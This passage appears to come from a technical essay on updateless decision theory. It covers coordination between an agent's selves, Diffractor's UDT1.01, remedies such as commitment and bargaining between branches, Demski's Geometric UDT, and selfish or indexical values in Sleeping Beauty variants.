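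The change does help an agent that weighs probabilities. If each copy believes that the other will do the opposite, copy 1 expects $40 from A and $20 from B, while copy 2 expects $20 from A and $40 from B. Copy 1 therefore chooses A and copy 2 chooses B, so they succeed with a belief that did not help them in Dai's version. If they believe that they will choose the same action, they still expect $0 from either one.

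The common-interest game with payoffs of 2, 1 and 0 fits both descriptions of UDT1.1. The game has two equilibria, and the agent's two selves observe different things. An agent that relies on proofs can't establish what either action is worth, so it needs UDT1.1 to get the payoff of 2 at all. An agent that weighs probabilities may reach either equilibrium and needs UDT1.1 to select the better one.

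Demski hoped to extend the selection of equilibria to players with different utility functions. He proposed giving them a "cooperative oracle", an imaginary source of probabilities about what everyone will do. Players who respond rationally to these probabilities would reach a Nash equilibrium, and the oracle would lead them to one that is close to optimal, where optimal means that no other equilibrium is better for everybody. cousin_it saw this as one more solution imposed on the players from above, and preferred to limit decision theory to the problems it can handle and leave bargaining to game theory.

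He was also puzzled that two later theories, Stuart Armstrong's anthropic decision theory and Eliezer Yudkowsky's functional decision theory, had gone back to having the agent choose an action for each observation.

### How much each method can coordinate

These games illustrate the differences in coordinating power that Dai pointed out in a comment on *CDT=EDT=UDT*. The weakest method comes first:

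| Method | Same observation (first button game) | Different observations, same action needed (payoffs 2, 1, 0) | Different observations, opposite actions needed (Dai's copies) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Causal reasoning with self-indication** | May stay at $100 | May stay at 1 | Not assured |
| **Evidential reasoning with self-sampling** | Reaches $200 | May stay at 1 | Not assured |
| **UDT1.0** | Reaches $200 | Reaches 2 if it expects the selves to act alike | Not assured |
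| **UDT1.1** | Reaches $200 | Reaches 2 | Reaches $20 with a common tie-breaking rule |

In the first button game, a causal reasoner takes Bob's action as given even if he is her exact copy, while an evidential reasoner treats the two presses as a single choice and compares $200 with $100.

UDT1.0 can also coordinate selves that see different things, because M(x, a, E) may link their choices. If the heads-self believes the tails-self will make the same choice, it compares 2 with 1 and chooses A. This belief doesn't help Dai's two copies, who have to act differently from each other.

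UDT1.0 also avoids a problem in Dai's variant of the absent-minded driver, where a causal reasoner can get stuck always exiting. The driver's algorithm receives the same input at both intersections, so one output determines both choices, and UDT1.0 gives a single answer, which is to continue.

### When choosing locally might suffice

UDT1.1's ability to coordinate requires a lot of computation. Suppose an agent has two actions and receives one of two observations at each step for ten steps. It could have to act in 1,023 different situations, and the number of deterministic policies has 308 digits. In general, with |A| actions, |O| observations and n steps, there are roughly |A| raised to the power |O|ⁿ policies, so the number of policies is doubly exponential in the number of steps.

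No shortcut for choosing a policy works in every world. For any policy, however arbitrary, we can describe a world that rewards the agent only if it follows that policy exactly. An agent that may be in any of these worlds has to consider policies one by one.

In *UDT1.01*, a sequence of posts about fitting updateless decision theory to agents with limited computing power, Diffractor (2024) considers only worlds where certain quantities are *affine* in the policy. Each of these quantities is a constant plus a weighted sum of the action probabilities, with fixed weights. Changing what the agent does in one situation then has the same effect on these quantities whatever it does in the others.

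Two of the games show why this matters. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, let the heads-self pay with probability a and the tails-self with probability b. Then

V = 4,950a + 4,950b,

which is affine. Each self can maximise its own term, and the result is the optimal policy. The problem isn't separable, since each payment benefits the other branch, but it doesn't have to be. What counts is that the size of the benefit is fixed.

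In Dai's problem, let copy 1 choose A with probability a and copy 2 with probability b. Then

V = 20a + 20b − 40ab.

The last term multiplies the two choices together. If copy 1 raises a, V changes at the rate 20 − 40b, which is positive when b is below 1/2 and negative when b is above it. Copy 1 therefore can't tell whether A is good or bad until it knows what copy 2 is doing.

An affine V guarantees good local choices, but local choices can also be good when V isn't affine. In the second button game, if Alice obeys with probability a and Bob with probability b, each wins 100a + 100b + 300ab dollars on average. This formula also contains a product, so it isn't affine, but more obedience by either player always raises the total, so neither needs to know the other's plans.

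Diffractor first applies the restriction to the probabilities of observations. In every situation, the chance of each possible next observation has to be affine in the policy. The *influence* of an action in one situation on events in another is then well defined. An influence of 0.03, for instance, means that switching from one action to the other shifts the chance of an observation elsewhere by 3 percentage points.

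This restriction greatly shortens the description of a world. Without it, the agent needs separate probabilities for every policy it might have. For two actions, two observations and ten steps, the number of entries is 312 digits long. Under the restriction, the agent only needs to know how each situation influences every other situation, which takes about 4 million entries. The number of entries then grows exponentially with the number of steps instead of doubly exponentially.

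UDT1.0 needs V to be affine, and affine observation probabilities do not guarantee that. Diffractor gives the example of a "Surprise Game", in which the agent can take a safe 0.5 or fight a monster. Fighting pays 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The agent fights with probability p, and the monster is prepared with the same probability. Each probability is affine in p, but the agent wins only if it fights and the monster is unprepared, which happens with probability p(1 − p). The expected payoff is 0.5 + 0.5p − p², which peaks at 9/16 when p = 1/4.

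Diffractor gets around this by aiming for a good policy instead of the best one. Near any policy, a smooth V is approximately affine, so a self that has an estimate of the agent's overall policy can work out which action would raise V if the agent took it slightly more often. In the Surprise Game, fighting slightly more often helps if p is below 1/4 and hurts if p is above it. An agent could calculate this once and then take the recommended action, fighting if it thought its chance of fighting was below 1/4 and otherwise playing safe. If the agent predicts itself well, its estimate should settle close to 1/4, and its behaviour will look random although it never uses a random number.

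Small improvements of this kind can still end at a poor equilibrium, such as both selves choosing B in the game with payoffs of 2, 1 or 0. Diffractor accepts this limitation and sets aside deliberate coordination between branches, hoping that realistic problems offer so many directions for improvement that the agent rarely gets stuck. This remains a hope, because the algorithm was planned for the eighth of ten posts, and by December 2025 the sequence's index listed only the first five.

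The approach also assumes that the agent's selves agree about how much influence each action has. *UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea*, the fourth post, points out that agreement is easy when the agent starts with a correct description of its world, because all its selves can consult the same facts. But if the agent discovers these influences only after thinking for a while, its initial self can't tell its later selves what to do.

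## How updated selves might still coordinate

An agent that updates can't simply adopt UDT1.1, because its selves no longer share the objective that UDT1.1 maximises. It may still be able to avoid the losses that updating causes. It can treat its choice as evidence of what its other selves would do, allow for the possibility that it is a predictor's simulation, commit itself before it observes anything, or follow terms that its selves would accept in a negotiation. None of these remedies works everywhere:

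| Problem | Correlation | Doubt about being simulated | Prior commitment | Bargaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Matching on a or b** | Fails | Removes the conflict, but both may still choose b | Solves it | Reaches a compromise |
| **Counterfactual prisoner's dilemma** | Solves it | Solves it | Solves it | Finds good terms but can't enforce them |
| **Counterfactual mugging** | Fails | Solves it | Solves it | Fails |
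| **Psy-Kosh's problem** | Can make it worse | Doesn't apply | Solves it | Fails |

The entries for doubt assume that whoever links the branches does so by simulating the agent.

### Correlation

In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, each self can pay $100, and Omega gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid on the other face of the coin. Let p be the heads-self's probability that the tails-self would pay, given that the heads-self pays, and let q be the same probability given that the heads-self refuses. An evidential reasoner values paying at 10,000p − 100 dollars and refusing at 10,000q dollars, so it pays if p exceeds q by more than one percentage point. In Leong's refined version, where $1 is at stake against $1 million in damage, any difference above one in a million is enough.

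The heads-self can reason this way without caring about the tails branch, which it has ruled out, because Omega's prediction about that branch determines what the agent receives on heads. But this reasoning works only if the heads-self learns something new from its choice. If Omega revealed its prediction before asking for the money, p and q would be equal and the heads-self would refuse.

*Updateless Decision Theory* points out that this kind of cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma is not a Nash equilibrium and is irrational under standard game theory. An evidential reasoner pays because it doesn't hold the other self's choice fixed.

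Even perfect correlation doesn't help in counterfactual mugging. The tails-self may be certain that Omega predicted its choice correctly, but the prediction affects the payoff only if the coin landed heads, to which the tails-self now assigns probability zero. *Updateless Decision Theory* therefore describes both causal and evidential decision theory as dynamically inconsistent in this problem.

Expecting correlation can also make coordination fail. In the matching game, the agent gets $30 on heads and $10 on tails if both selves choose a, $10 on heads and $20 on tails if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Suppose each self is sure that the other will choose as it does. The heads-self then chooses a, expecting $30 rather than $10, and the tails-self chooses b, expecting $20 rather than $10. Their choices differ, contrary to what both expected, so the agent gets nothing.

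Correlation also leads a decider to choose wrongly in Psy-Kosh's problem, even if she isn't certain of it. Suppose she expects the other deciders to say "nay" if she says "nay", and to say "yea" with probability s if she says "yea". Saying "nay" is worth $700 to her and "yea" is worth 900s + 10 dollars, so she says "nay" unless she is more than about 77 percent sure that the others would say "yea" too.

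### Doubt about being the simulation

In AlephNeil's version of counterfactual mugging, Omega predicts the agent's choice by questioning a model of it. An agent that hears the request may therefore be either the model in the heads branch or the real agent in the tails branch. If it thinks these equally likely, it calculates an expected value of $4,950 for paying, even after updating. Paying is worthwhile if the probability of being the model is above 1/101.

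This result requires the model to care about the real agent's money. The $10,000 goes to the real agent, and Omega may switch the model off before paying out. A model that wanted money only for itself would have no reason to hand over the $100.

The probabilities also depend on how Omega runs its simulations. Suppose it runs the model before every toss and ignores the answer if the coin lands tails. An agent that hears the request could then be the model on heads, the model on tails or the real agent on tails. If it weights each position by how often it expects to be there, each gets 1/3. Paying gains $10,000 in the first position, changes nothing in the second and costs $100 in the third, so it is worth $3,300 on average. The agent expects to hear the request 1.5 times per toss, so paying is again worth 1.5 × $3,300 = $4,950 per toss.

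The same doubt resolves the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, where a self that sees tails may be the model that Omega consults when the coin lands heads. In the matching game, a self with this doubt counts the payoffs in both branches, both of which V includes. The selves then have a common interest, but both choosing b remains an equilibrium.

Omega might instead predict the agent's choice from old records, without running anything that could wonder whether it was real. Cooper and colleagues suggest the agent should perhaps identify with the prediction anyway. On this view, whether an agent might be some other entity depends only on how that entity behaves or functions, and an accurate prediction will certainly match what the agent does. Someone who thinks only a conscious model could be "me" would reject this argument.

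### Whether doubt leads to the optimal policy

Cooper and colleagues ask whether doubts of this kind can always lead a causal reasoner to the optimal policy. In one of their examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora have robbed a bank and must each decide whether to testify against the other. Dorothea decides once. Theodora decides twice, with her memory of the first occasion erased, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea's payoffs are:

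| | Theodora cooperates both times | Theodora defects at least once |
|---|---|---|
| **Dorothea cooperates** | 3 | 0 |
| **Dorothea defects** | 5 | 2 |

Theodora tends to act like her sister, but she is less decisive. Her behaviour is the same as if, each time, she ran three simulations of Dorothea and followed the majority with probability 5/6. That makes six simulated decisions and one real one, so Dorothea gives a probability of 6/7 to being in a simulation. The table compares her policies by their prior expected payoff, and shows which of them she would have no reason to abandon if she considered changing only her present action:

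| Chance that Dorothea cooperates | Expected payoff | Compatible with causal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **About 0.88** | 2.19 | Yes |
| **1** | 2.08 | No |
| **0** | 2.08 | Yes |
| **About 0.36** | 1.68 | Yes |

Doubt allows a causal reasoner to follow the first policy, which is optimal, but it also allows her to follow the last one, which is the worst of all her policies. It also allows her to always defect, because if every other simulated Dorothea defects, they outvote a single one that cooperates.

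Simulations can't reproduce every kind of dependence exactly. In a second version, medication makes Dorothea choose at random one time in five. If she would otherwise cooperate with probability p, Theodora cooperates on each occasion with probability √(0.8p + 0.1). No rule based on a fixed number of simulated choices gives this square root, because such rules produce only polynomials. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulations can approximate any continuous dependence as closely as one likes. If the dependence is also differentiable, they don't need simulations and can instead weight each position by how strongly the choice made there responds to the agent's policy.

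With one set of these weights, Dorothea assigns probability 5/6 to being Theodora and 1/6 to being herself. Cooperating is then worth 1/6 more to her than defecting, which matches the optimal policy of always cooperating. But infinitely many sets of weights would work equally well, and Theodora doesn't have to simulate anyone, so it is hard to regard the 5/6 as an ordinary belief about where Dorothea is. It serves to make the calculation for one action agree with the calculation for the whole policy.

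A further difficulty arises when selves observe different things. If the twins wore shoes of different colours, a causal reasoner who considered only positions with her own shoe colour could never suspect that she was her sister's simulation, so she would defect. Cooper and colleagues therefore allow an agent to give some probability to positions where it would see something else. When the agent can make several observations, they apply their method to each one in turn, holding the rest of the policy fixed. Every optimal policy passes this test if the dependence is differentiable, but so do equilibria in which different selves fail to coordinate.

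Where the dependence can jump, no reasonable way of assigning probabilities always works. "Reasonable" here means two things. First, the agent gives some probability to being an exact copy of itself that might exist, and believes that its action there makes the copy more likely to take the same action. Second, the agent gives no probability to situations that its policy makes impossible.

An evidential reasoner can have problems if she adds this kind of doubt. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* lists "double-counting" and sets of bets that guarantee a loss among the standard objections to the combination. Suppose the clear box holds $600,000 in the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor simulates the agent half the time and otherwise fills the opaque box at random. Taking both boxes is then worth $850,000 on average, and taking only the opaque box is worth $750,000.

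The agent decides twice if there is a simulation and once if there isn't, so the position-weighting rule makes her 2/3 sure that there is one. An evidential reasoner also treats her real and simulated choices as the same. She values taking only the opaque box at about $833,000 and taking both at about $767,000, so she takes only the opaque box, which is the worse choice. She gave the branch with the simulation extra weight because it contains two decisions, and then credited her choice with the effects of both. A causal reasoner with the same probabilities considers one decision at a time. She expects that leaving the clear box would gain her about $333,000 and lose her $400,000, so she takes both.

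### Commitment before observing

An agent that hears about counterfactual mugging before the toss still maximises V, so it would like the tails-self to pay. Philosophers distinguish three kinds of chooser by how they handle a plan that a later self may not want to carry out. A *naive* chooser adopts the plan that looks best now and assumes it will follow it. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what it will want to do later and considers only plans it would carry out. A *resolute* chooser adopts the best plan and keeps to it even when its later preferences favour something else.

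| Chooser | Plan before the toss | Action on tails | Prior expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Naive** | Pay | Refuse | $0 |
| **Sophisticated** | Refuse | Refuse | $0 |
| **Resolute** | Pay | Pay | $4,950 |

The naive and the sophisticated chooser end up with the same amount, but they respond differently to an offer of a binding contract before the toss. The sophisticated chooser knows that it would refuse to pay without the contract, so it will buy one at any price below $4,950. The naive chooser thinks it will pay anyway, so it sees no use for a contract. Odysseus was sophisticated in this sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, he foresaw that the Sirens' singing would lure him into danger, so he had his companions tie him to the mast.

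Commitment can solve all four problems in the opening table, because the agent chooses for every self before any of them has updated. In the matching game, it would commit both selves to choosing a. Before learning who the deciders were, the ten people in Psy-Kosh's problem could bind themselves to say "nay".

It is debatable whether the sophisticated chooser is inconsistent, since it never plans to pay and so abandons no plan when it refuses. In a LessWrong discussion of decision theories under which an agent would like to commit to paying but later refuses, Sylvester Kollin objected that a sophisticated chooser also refuses to pay and is still dynamically consistent.

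Wei Dai accepted that this seemed to be the standard meaning of the term and proposed a different test. Suppose an agent can rewrite itself to use any decision theory. Before learning how the coin landed, a sophisticated chooser would rewrite itself into an agent that pays. It therefore doesn't endorse its own way of choosing, even though it always does what it planned. Kollin compared this with what philosophers call self-recommendation, where a decision theory counts itself among the theories that an agent may use. He agreed that sophisticated choice might undermine itself, but thought this could depend on how one interprets it.

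*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory* uses a stronger definition of dynamic consistency, under which a plan is rational to choose in advance if and only if it is rational to carry out. The sophisticated chooser fails this test because it would choose to pay if it could be sure of following whatever plan it chose, but once it has seen tails, it no longer considers paying rational.

A commenter on *Two Types of Updatelessness* argues that, under ordinary expected utility theory, an agent should accept an offer today to be rewritten as something that will pay in tomorrow's counterfactual mugging. The commenter therefore sees no point in studying theories that would replace themselves. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) investigates more generally when agents keep their properties over time, and sketches results for expected utility maximisers that use several versions of updateless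 decision theory. In *Against dynamic consistency*, DiGiovanni rejects the demand that an agent be consistent over time, because he doesn't regard an agent at different times as a single decision-maker.

Even an agent that is free to rewrite itself may not become fully updateless. Cooper and colleagues consider a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prediction is based on the agent's genes. A causal reasoner cannot affect that prediction by making a commitment after she is born, so she still plans to take both boxes. Likewise, if Omega made its forecast last year, a causal reasoner who plans before today's toss treats the forecast as fixed and values paying at −$50, as calculated earlier. She will bind herself to pay only if Omega has not yet made its forecast. An evidential reasoner would commit in either case, since her commitment is evidence of Omega's forecast.

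Resolute choice needs no contract or rewriting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman, David Gauthier and Edward McClennen all hold that adopting a plan can change what it is rational to do later, even if the payoffs stay the same. Gauthier and McClennen go furthest, since they think a rational person follows the deliberative procedure that best serves her concerns, even if it doesn't always tell her to take the best action available at each moment.

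Gauthier and McClennen apply their theory to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle of 1983. A billionaire will pay someone $1 million tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that would make her ill for a day. By the afternoon she either has the money or doesn't, so drinking gains her nothing. If she foresees that she won't drink, she can't form the intention and doesn't get the million. Gauthier and McClennen conclude that she should adopt the plan and then drink. Others find this so implausible that they count it against the theory.

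A resolute chooser needs more resolve to pay Omega than to drink the toxin. The person who drinks is a millionaire because of her plan, while the self that pays Omega has lost $100 and the reward went to a branch that it now considers impossible. Bratman's version of resoluteness probably doesn't support paying. He wants planners to avoid changes of plan that they will later regret, which helps someone who keeps putting off saving for retirement. But an agent that refuses to pay on tails keeps its $100, and it has nothing to regret as long as it judges by its updated probabilities.

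Resolute choice also requires the agent to have made a plan beforehand. In Nesov's original problem the agent gets no advance notice, so a resolute agent that had never considered such cases would have no plan to keep to. It could instead have adopted a general plan to do whatever it would have wanted to commit itself to. If it kept to that plan in every case, it would behave like an updateless agent.

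### Bargaining between branches

Two selves in different branches can't negotiate, but each can work out what they would agree on and act accordingly. A standard method for working this out is the *Nash bargaining solution*. As *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* explains, each party identifies the best outcome it could get without an agreement, known as its threat point or BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"). The solution is the outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over these fallbacks.

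In the matching game, let the fallback be $0 for each self, which is what they get if their choices differ. Suppose also that both selves can see the same random signal, and that it tells them both to choose a with probability s and otherwise tells them both to choose b. The heads-self expects 10 + 20s dollars and the tails-self expects 20 − 10s dollars. The product of their gains is

(10 + 20s)(20 − 10s) = 200 + 300s − 200s²,

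which is highest when s = 3/4. The heads-self then expects $25 and the tails-self $12.50. Under V, this agreement is worth $18.75, compared with $20 for the optimal policy of always choosing a. The agent gives up $1.25 on average because the bargain protects the tails-self. *Unpacking Geometric Rationality* notes that maximising a product can favour a mixture of actions in this way, whereas an agent that maximises a single expected utility never does better by randomising.

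The signal has to be the same in both branches. The agent could write down a random number before the toss and let each self consult it afterwards. A die rolled after the toss wouldn't work, because it might land differently in the two branches. Once the signal has appeared, neither self has any reason to deviate from it. For instance, if the signal selects a, the tails-self gets only $10, but it would get nothing if it chose b while the heads-self chose a.

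The terms depend on the fallback. If the selves would otherwise play the game's randomised equilibrium, the heads-self can expect $7.50 and the tails-self about $6.67. Although the heads-self has the slightly better fallback, s drops to about 0.60. Each dollar the tails-self gives up brings the heads-self $2, so raising both fallbacks by similar amounts helps the tails-self more. The agreement is then worth about $18.02 under V.

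The probability of heads doesn't affect these terms, because multiplying one party's gains by a constant leaves the best value of s unchanged. If heads had a prior probability of only 1/4, the bargain with fallbacks of $0 would still choose a with probability s = 3/4. It would be worth about $15.63 under V, while always choosing b would be worth $17.50. Raising each self's gain to the power of its branch's probability before multiplying the gains together restores some of the prior's influence. With heads at 1/4, s falls to 1/8 and V rises to about $17.19.

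In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, selves that bargain would agree on the policy under which both pay, since each gains $9,900 over its fallback of $0. But neither has a reason to keep the agreement, because each could save $100 by refusing while the other paid. The agreement holds only if the selves' decisions are correlated or a commitment enforces it.

In counterfactual mugging, the updated selves can't reach an agreement. The heads-self would gain $10,000 if the tails-self paid, so it would be willing to give $101 in return. But nothing it does affects the tails branch, and money in the heads branch is worth nothing to the tails-self, which has ruled heads out. Any policy that sometimes pays leaves the tails-self worse off than its fallback of refusing, so the selves refuse. A trade becomes possible if the heads-self can also make a payment that benefits the tails branch, which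 turns the problem into the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma. The non-decider in Psy-Kosh's problem also has nothing to offer, because nobody asks her for an answer.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

In November 2025, Abram Demski proposed a different kind of bargain in *Geometric UDT*, between the hypotheses into which an agent divides its prior. A single hypothesis may cover many branches and many selves. The hypotheses bargain over the agent's whole policy, and the fallback is the policy an updating decision theory would follow. Demski chooses the policy that maximises the product of the hypotheses' gains over this fallback. The proposal makes concrete an idea he had defended in *In defense of open-minded UDT*.

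Demski's motivating case is a superintelligent machine that has to learn what humans value. Suppose they value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and the machine will find out which within seconds. Filling a world with rainbows is worth 100 if humans value rainbows, and filling it with puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies. In one version of the problem, each hypothesis about human values assigns value only to what happens in the world where it is true. In the other, the hypotheses are "nosy neighbours", which assign value just as much to what the machine would have done in the other world.

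| Policy | Expected utility, own world only | Expected utility, nosy neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| **Always make puppies** | 45 | 90 |
| **Always make rainbows** | 50 | 100 |
| **Make what humans value in each world** | 95 | 95 |
| **Make the opposite in each world** | 0 | 95 |

In the first version, UDT1.1 makes whatever humans turn out to value. In the second, it makes rainbows even after learning that humans value puppies. Demski could avoid this by giving nosy hypotheses a probability of zero, but he thinks human values may well be nosy. For example, someone who cares about what happens in an abstract mathematical world cares about it whichever world is real.

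Under Demski's proposal, the fallback in the second version is to make what humans value in each world, which gives the rainbow hypothesis 100 and the puppy hypothesis 90. With these numbers, no policy improves on the fallback for both hypotheses, because any policy that gives one more gives the other less. The machine therefore never adopts the all-rainbow policy, which would give the puppy hypothesis 0.

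A trade becomes possible if puppies and rainbows are worth different amounts in different worlds. Suppose rainbows were worth 200 in the puppy world and puppies were worth 180 in the rainbow world, with the other values unchanged. The hypotheses would agree to make rainbows in the puppy world and puppies in the rainbow world, and each would get twice its fallback.

How the agent divides its prior into hypotheses can determine what it does. In counterfactual mugging, if heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying puts the tails hypothesis $100 below its fallback, so the agent refuses. If the agent instead has a single hypothesis that the coin is fair, that hypothesis covers both branches and paying raises its expected value by $4,950, so the agent pays. Demski suggests weighting the hypotheses by their probabilities, which makes the solution less sensitive to how the prior is divided.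 But weighting doesn't help here, because paying would still put the tails hypothesis below its fallback.

The policy that Demski's agent selects also maximises expected utility, but under what he calls a "fair" prior, which may differ from the agent's "honest" one. In the matching game, the bargain to choose a three times in four would be optimal if heads had a probability of 1/3, because both choosing a and both choosing b would then be worth the same. It isn't optimal when heads and tails are equally likely. The bargain in effect gives more weight to tails, the branch that the optimal policy serves less well.

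One commenter argued that the all-rainbow policy is correct in the second version. If it doesn't matter under either hypothesis which world is real, there is no point in finding out, and the machine should make rainbows because they take fewer resources. Demski agreed that this would follow if the even odds were the best description of what people want. But he had in mind people who have definite values and don't know what those values are. If they value puppies, making only rainbows is a catastrophe that the machine could have avoided.

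Demski also argued that his proposal is better by people's true values, whatever those turn out to be. That holds only in comparison with an agent that updates, and even then the proposal may only match it. If humans value rainbows, the all-rainbow policy yields 200 and the fallback only 100, so people who adopt the proposal accept a worse result in that case as insurance against the other.

The product rule has technical problems too. Another commenter noticed that two losses multiply to a positive number, so the rule has to exclude policies that fall below the fallback. Demski pointed out a more serious problem with hypotheses whose values are exact opposites. Any gain for one is a loss for the other, so every policy acceptable to both gives them zero gain, which makes the product zero. The rule then scores the fallback the same as a policy that would benefit all the remaining hypotheses.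 A machine that learns values from data might consider so many utility functions that each has its opposite among them, in which case no policy could improve on the fallback for all of them. Demski suggested that the policy might then need to satisfy only a "winning coalition" of hypotheses, chosen so that it very probably includes the true human values.

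## When updateless selves stop sharing one objective

When an agent declines to update, each of its selves maximizes V(p) = Σ_w P(w) U(w, p), whatever that self has seen. The selves share one objective only if they all use the same prior P and the same utility function U, and declining to update guarantees neither. Copies may each want money for themselves, an agent may have to find out what it values, and a self that has thought for longer may assign different probabilities.

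### Utility functions that point at "me"

An *indexical utility function* refers to "me" or "here". *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) gives the example of two nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong". They share the same words, but they want different things if they live in different countries. Copies of one agent can also want different things in this way.

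U(w, p) has no room for such a preference, because it gives the value of a branch without specifying who is judging. An indexical agent needs a separate function U_i for each copy i, and that copy maximises

V_i(p) = Σ_w P(w) U_i(w, p).

The prior is the same for every copy, and none of them has dropped a branch. Their objectives differ all the same.

A comment on Wei Dai's *Where do selfish values come from?* (2011) describes a case where an agent is about to be copied. One of the copies will then choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy.

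| Choice | The copy that chooses | The other copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep the pleasure** | 1 | 0 | 1/2 |
| **Give it to the other copy** | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Before it is copied, an egoist that might become either copy hopes the chooser will give the pleasure away. But if the chooser is still an egoist, it keeps the pleasure. There is no coin flip and only one branch, so the chooser has learned only which copy it is. The egoist would therefore like to become a different kind of agent before it is copied.

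Copies can agree without valuing one another equally. If copy 1 is the chooser and both copies weight copy 1's pleasure three times as heavily as copy 2's, both think copy 1 should keep the pleasure, by 3 to 2. They agree because their utility function refers to copy 1 by name rather than as "me".

### How Sleeping Beauty bets

Armstrong works out how such differences affect a bet in the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On heads they wake her on Monday only. On tails they wake her on Monday, make her forget it, and wake her again on Tuesday. She can't tell the awakenings apart. Philosophers have long disputed whether she should give heads a probability of 1/2 or 1/3 when she wakes. Armstrong sets that question aside and uses his *anthropic decision theory* to determine what she should do, based only on the coin's prior odds and her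 preferences.

Each time Beauty wakes, the experimenters offer her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Suppose she buys at a price of £x. If she cares only about some cause to which all the money goes, she loses x on heads and gains 1 − x twice on tails:

½(−x) + ½ · 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2

She should buy at any price below £2/3, or about 67p. If she cares about the average welfare of her copies, the two gains on tails count as one, so buying the coupon at price x is worth 1/2 − x and she should pay no more than 50p.

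The selfish cases are easier to see in a variant with no original Beauty. The experimenters create one person if a coin lands heads and two if it lands tails. The two possible people are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and on heads each is equally likely to be the one created. The table gives the payoffs as Sleeping Beauty values them.

| What Sleeping Beauty cares about | Heads, she exists (1/4) | Heads, Snow White exists (1/4) | Tails, both exist (1/2) | Highest price |
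|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A cause, or the total welfare of the copies** | −x | −x | 2 − 2x | 67p |
| **The average welfare of the copies** | −x | −x | 1 − x | 50p |
| **Only her physical self** | −x | 0 | 1 − x | 67p |
| **Whoever is psychologically her, but not a second copy** | −x | −x | 1 − x | 50p |

At a price of 60p, the first Beauty expects to gain 10p by buying and the physically selfish one expects to gain 5p. The other two each expect to lose 10p. All four use the same prior for the coin and differ only in whom they care about, although someone who watched them bet might think that two of them gave tails a probability of 2/3 and the others 1/2.

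The average also depends on who is included in it. If Beauty averages over her copies and Ω other people, the highest price she should pay is 2(1 + Ω)/(4 + 3Ω) pounds. That is 50p when there is nobody else, about 57p with one other person and about 65p with ten, and it approaches 67p as the population grows.

Each of the two selfish Beauties has a copy who wants something different, yet the table lists a definite price for each, because the bet is the same for both copies. Identical copies will name the same price, so neither can gain at the other's expense. The conflict appears once the copies can tell themselves apart. Armstrong remarks that a Monday copy might not give up a chocolate so that her Tuesday copy could have three. A copy who knew it was Monday and cared only about herself would eat the chocolate.

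Armstrong's argument for the selfish prices is also weaker than his argument for the others. For an unselfish Beauty, he assumes she can commit her later selves to a plan. He exempts later selves whose preferences differ, as those of selfish copies do. For selfish copies, he adds the principle that agents should decide the same way in any two situations with the same possible joint decisions and the same payoffs. He concedes that a causal decision theorist could reject this principle because it seems to build in evidential reasoning.

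To cover agents that aren't identical, Armstrong introduces the *self-confirming linking*, a restriction on the agents' joint decisions that holds if they all believe it. For identical agents, the belief that they will decide alike is self-confirming, but the belief that they will decide in opposite ways is not, as with Dai's two numbered copies. Under his theory, an agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given that linking. But agents that aren't alike may disagree about who should get most of the gains, and he says the theory is incomplete without an agreed way of dividing them. Indexical selves therefore face a bargaining problem that not updating was supposed to prevent.

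### How an agent could come to be selfish

Dai's post describes three possible designs for a selfish agent. The first values its own perceptions. Dai's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that chooses actions by the rewards it expects to perceive. The second has a fixed utility function containing a detailed description of the agent whose welfare counts. The third starts out caring about everyone and, after each observation, stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation.

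This last agent never has to change its probabilities. Instead, its values change with what it observes, and they end up much like the function U_x described earlier, which is zero wherever observation x doesn't occur. It therefore refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, as an updating agent does. Dai says the agent that values its perceptions also refuses, and calls both designs reflectively inconsistent because each would want to change itself. The agent with the built-in description doesn't have this problem, but Dai thinks it can't be a model of people, who aren't born with detailed descriptions of themselves.

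One reader replied that a person needs only a pointer to whoever they favour. For comparison, a file position stored in a computer's memory picks out the right data on that computer, but would pick out something else on another. This may explain how a newborn can favour someone it can't describe. It also explains why copying causes trouble, because every copy has the same pointer, but it picks out a different person for each of them.

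A selfish agent that can rewrite itself could freeze its current values by replacing "me" with a fixed description. If it does this before anyone copies it, all its copies inherit one utility function, but if each copy does it afterwards, they become permanent rivals. Armstrong similarly believes selfishness isn't a stable concept, because agents that can change their definition of it will have reason to do so.

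Dai pointed out that people might not want to freeze their values. A person could decide that it was a mistake to let observations change what she cared about, and try to restore her earlier values. If she went back to the values she had before her first observation, she would no longer be selfish at all. Or she might keep her inconsistent way of deciding because she values it. Dai didn't know which of these to recommend.

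### Values that the agent has to learn

An agent's values may depend on what it has seen for reasons other than selfishness. Some researchers have proposed machines that learn from data what they ought to value. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) calls this value selection, because the agent selects the values it will come to have. Such an agent's selves may have different utility functions even if none of them is selfish.

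To choose a policy for selves with different objectives, the agent has to compare what one gains with what another loses. Suppose a coin toss determines whether an agent will grow up to love concerts or hiking. Omega will ask the concert-lover to give up ten concerts, and will give the hiker six hikes if it predicts that the concert-lover would have agreed. If a concert and a hike each count as one unit, agreeing loses five units on average and gains three, so the best policy is to refuse. If a hike counts as two units, the average gain is six, so the best policy is to agree.

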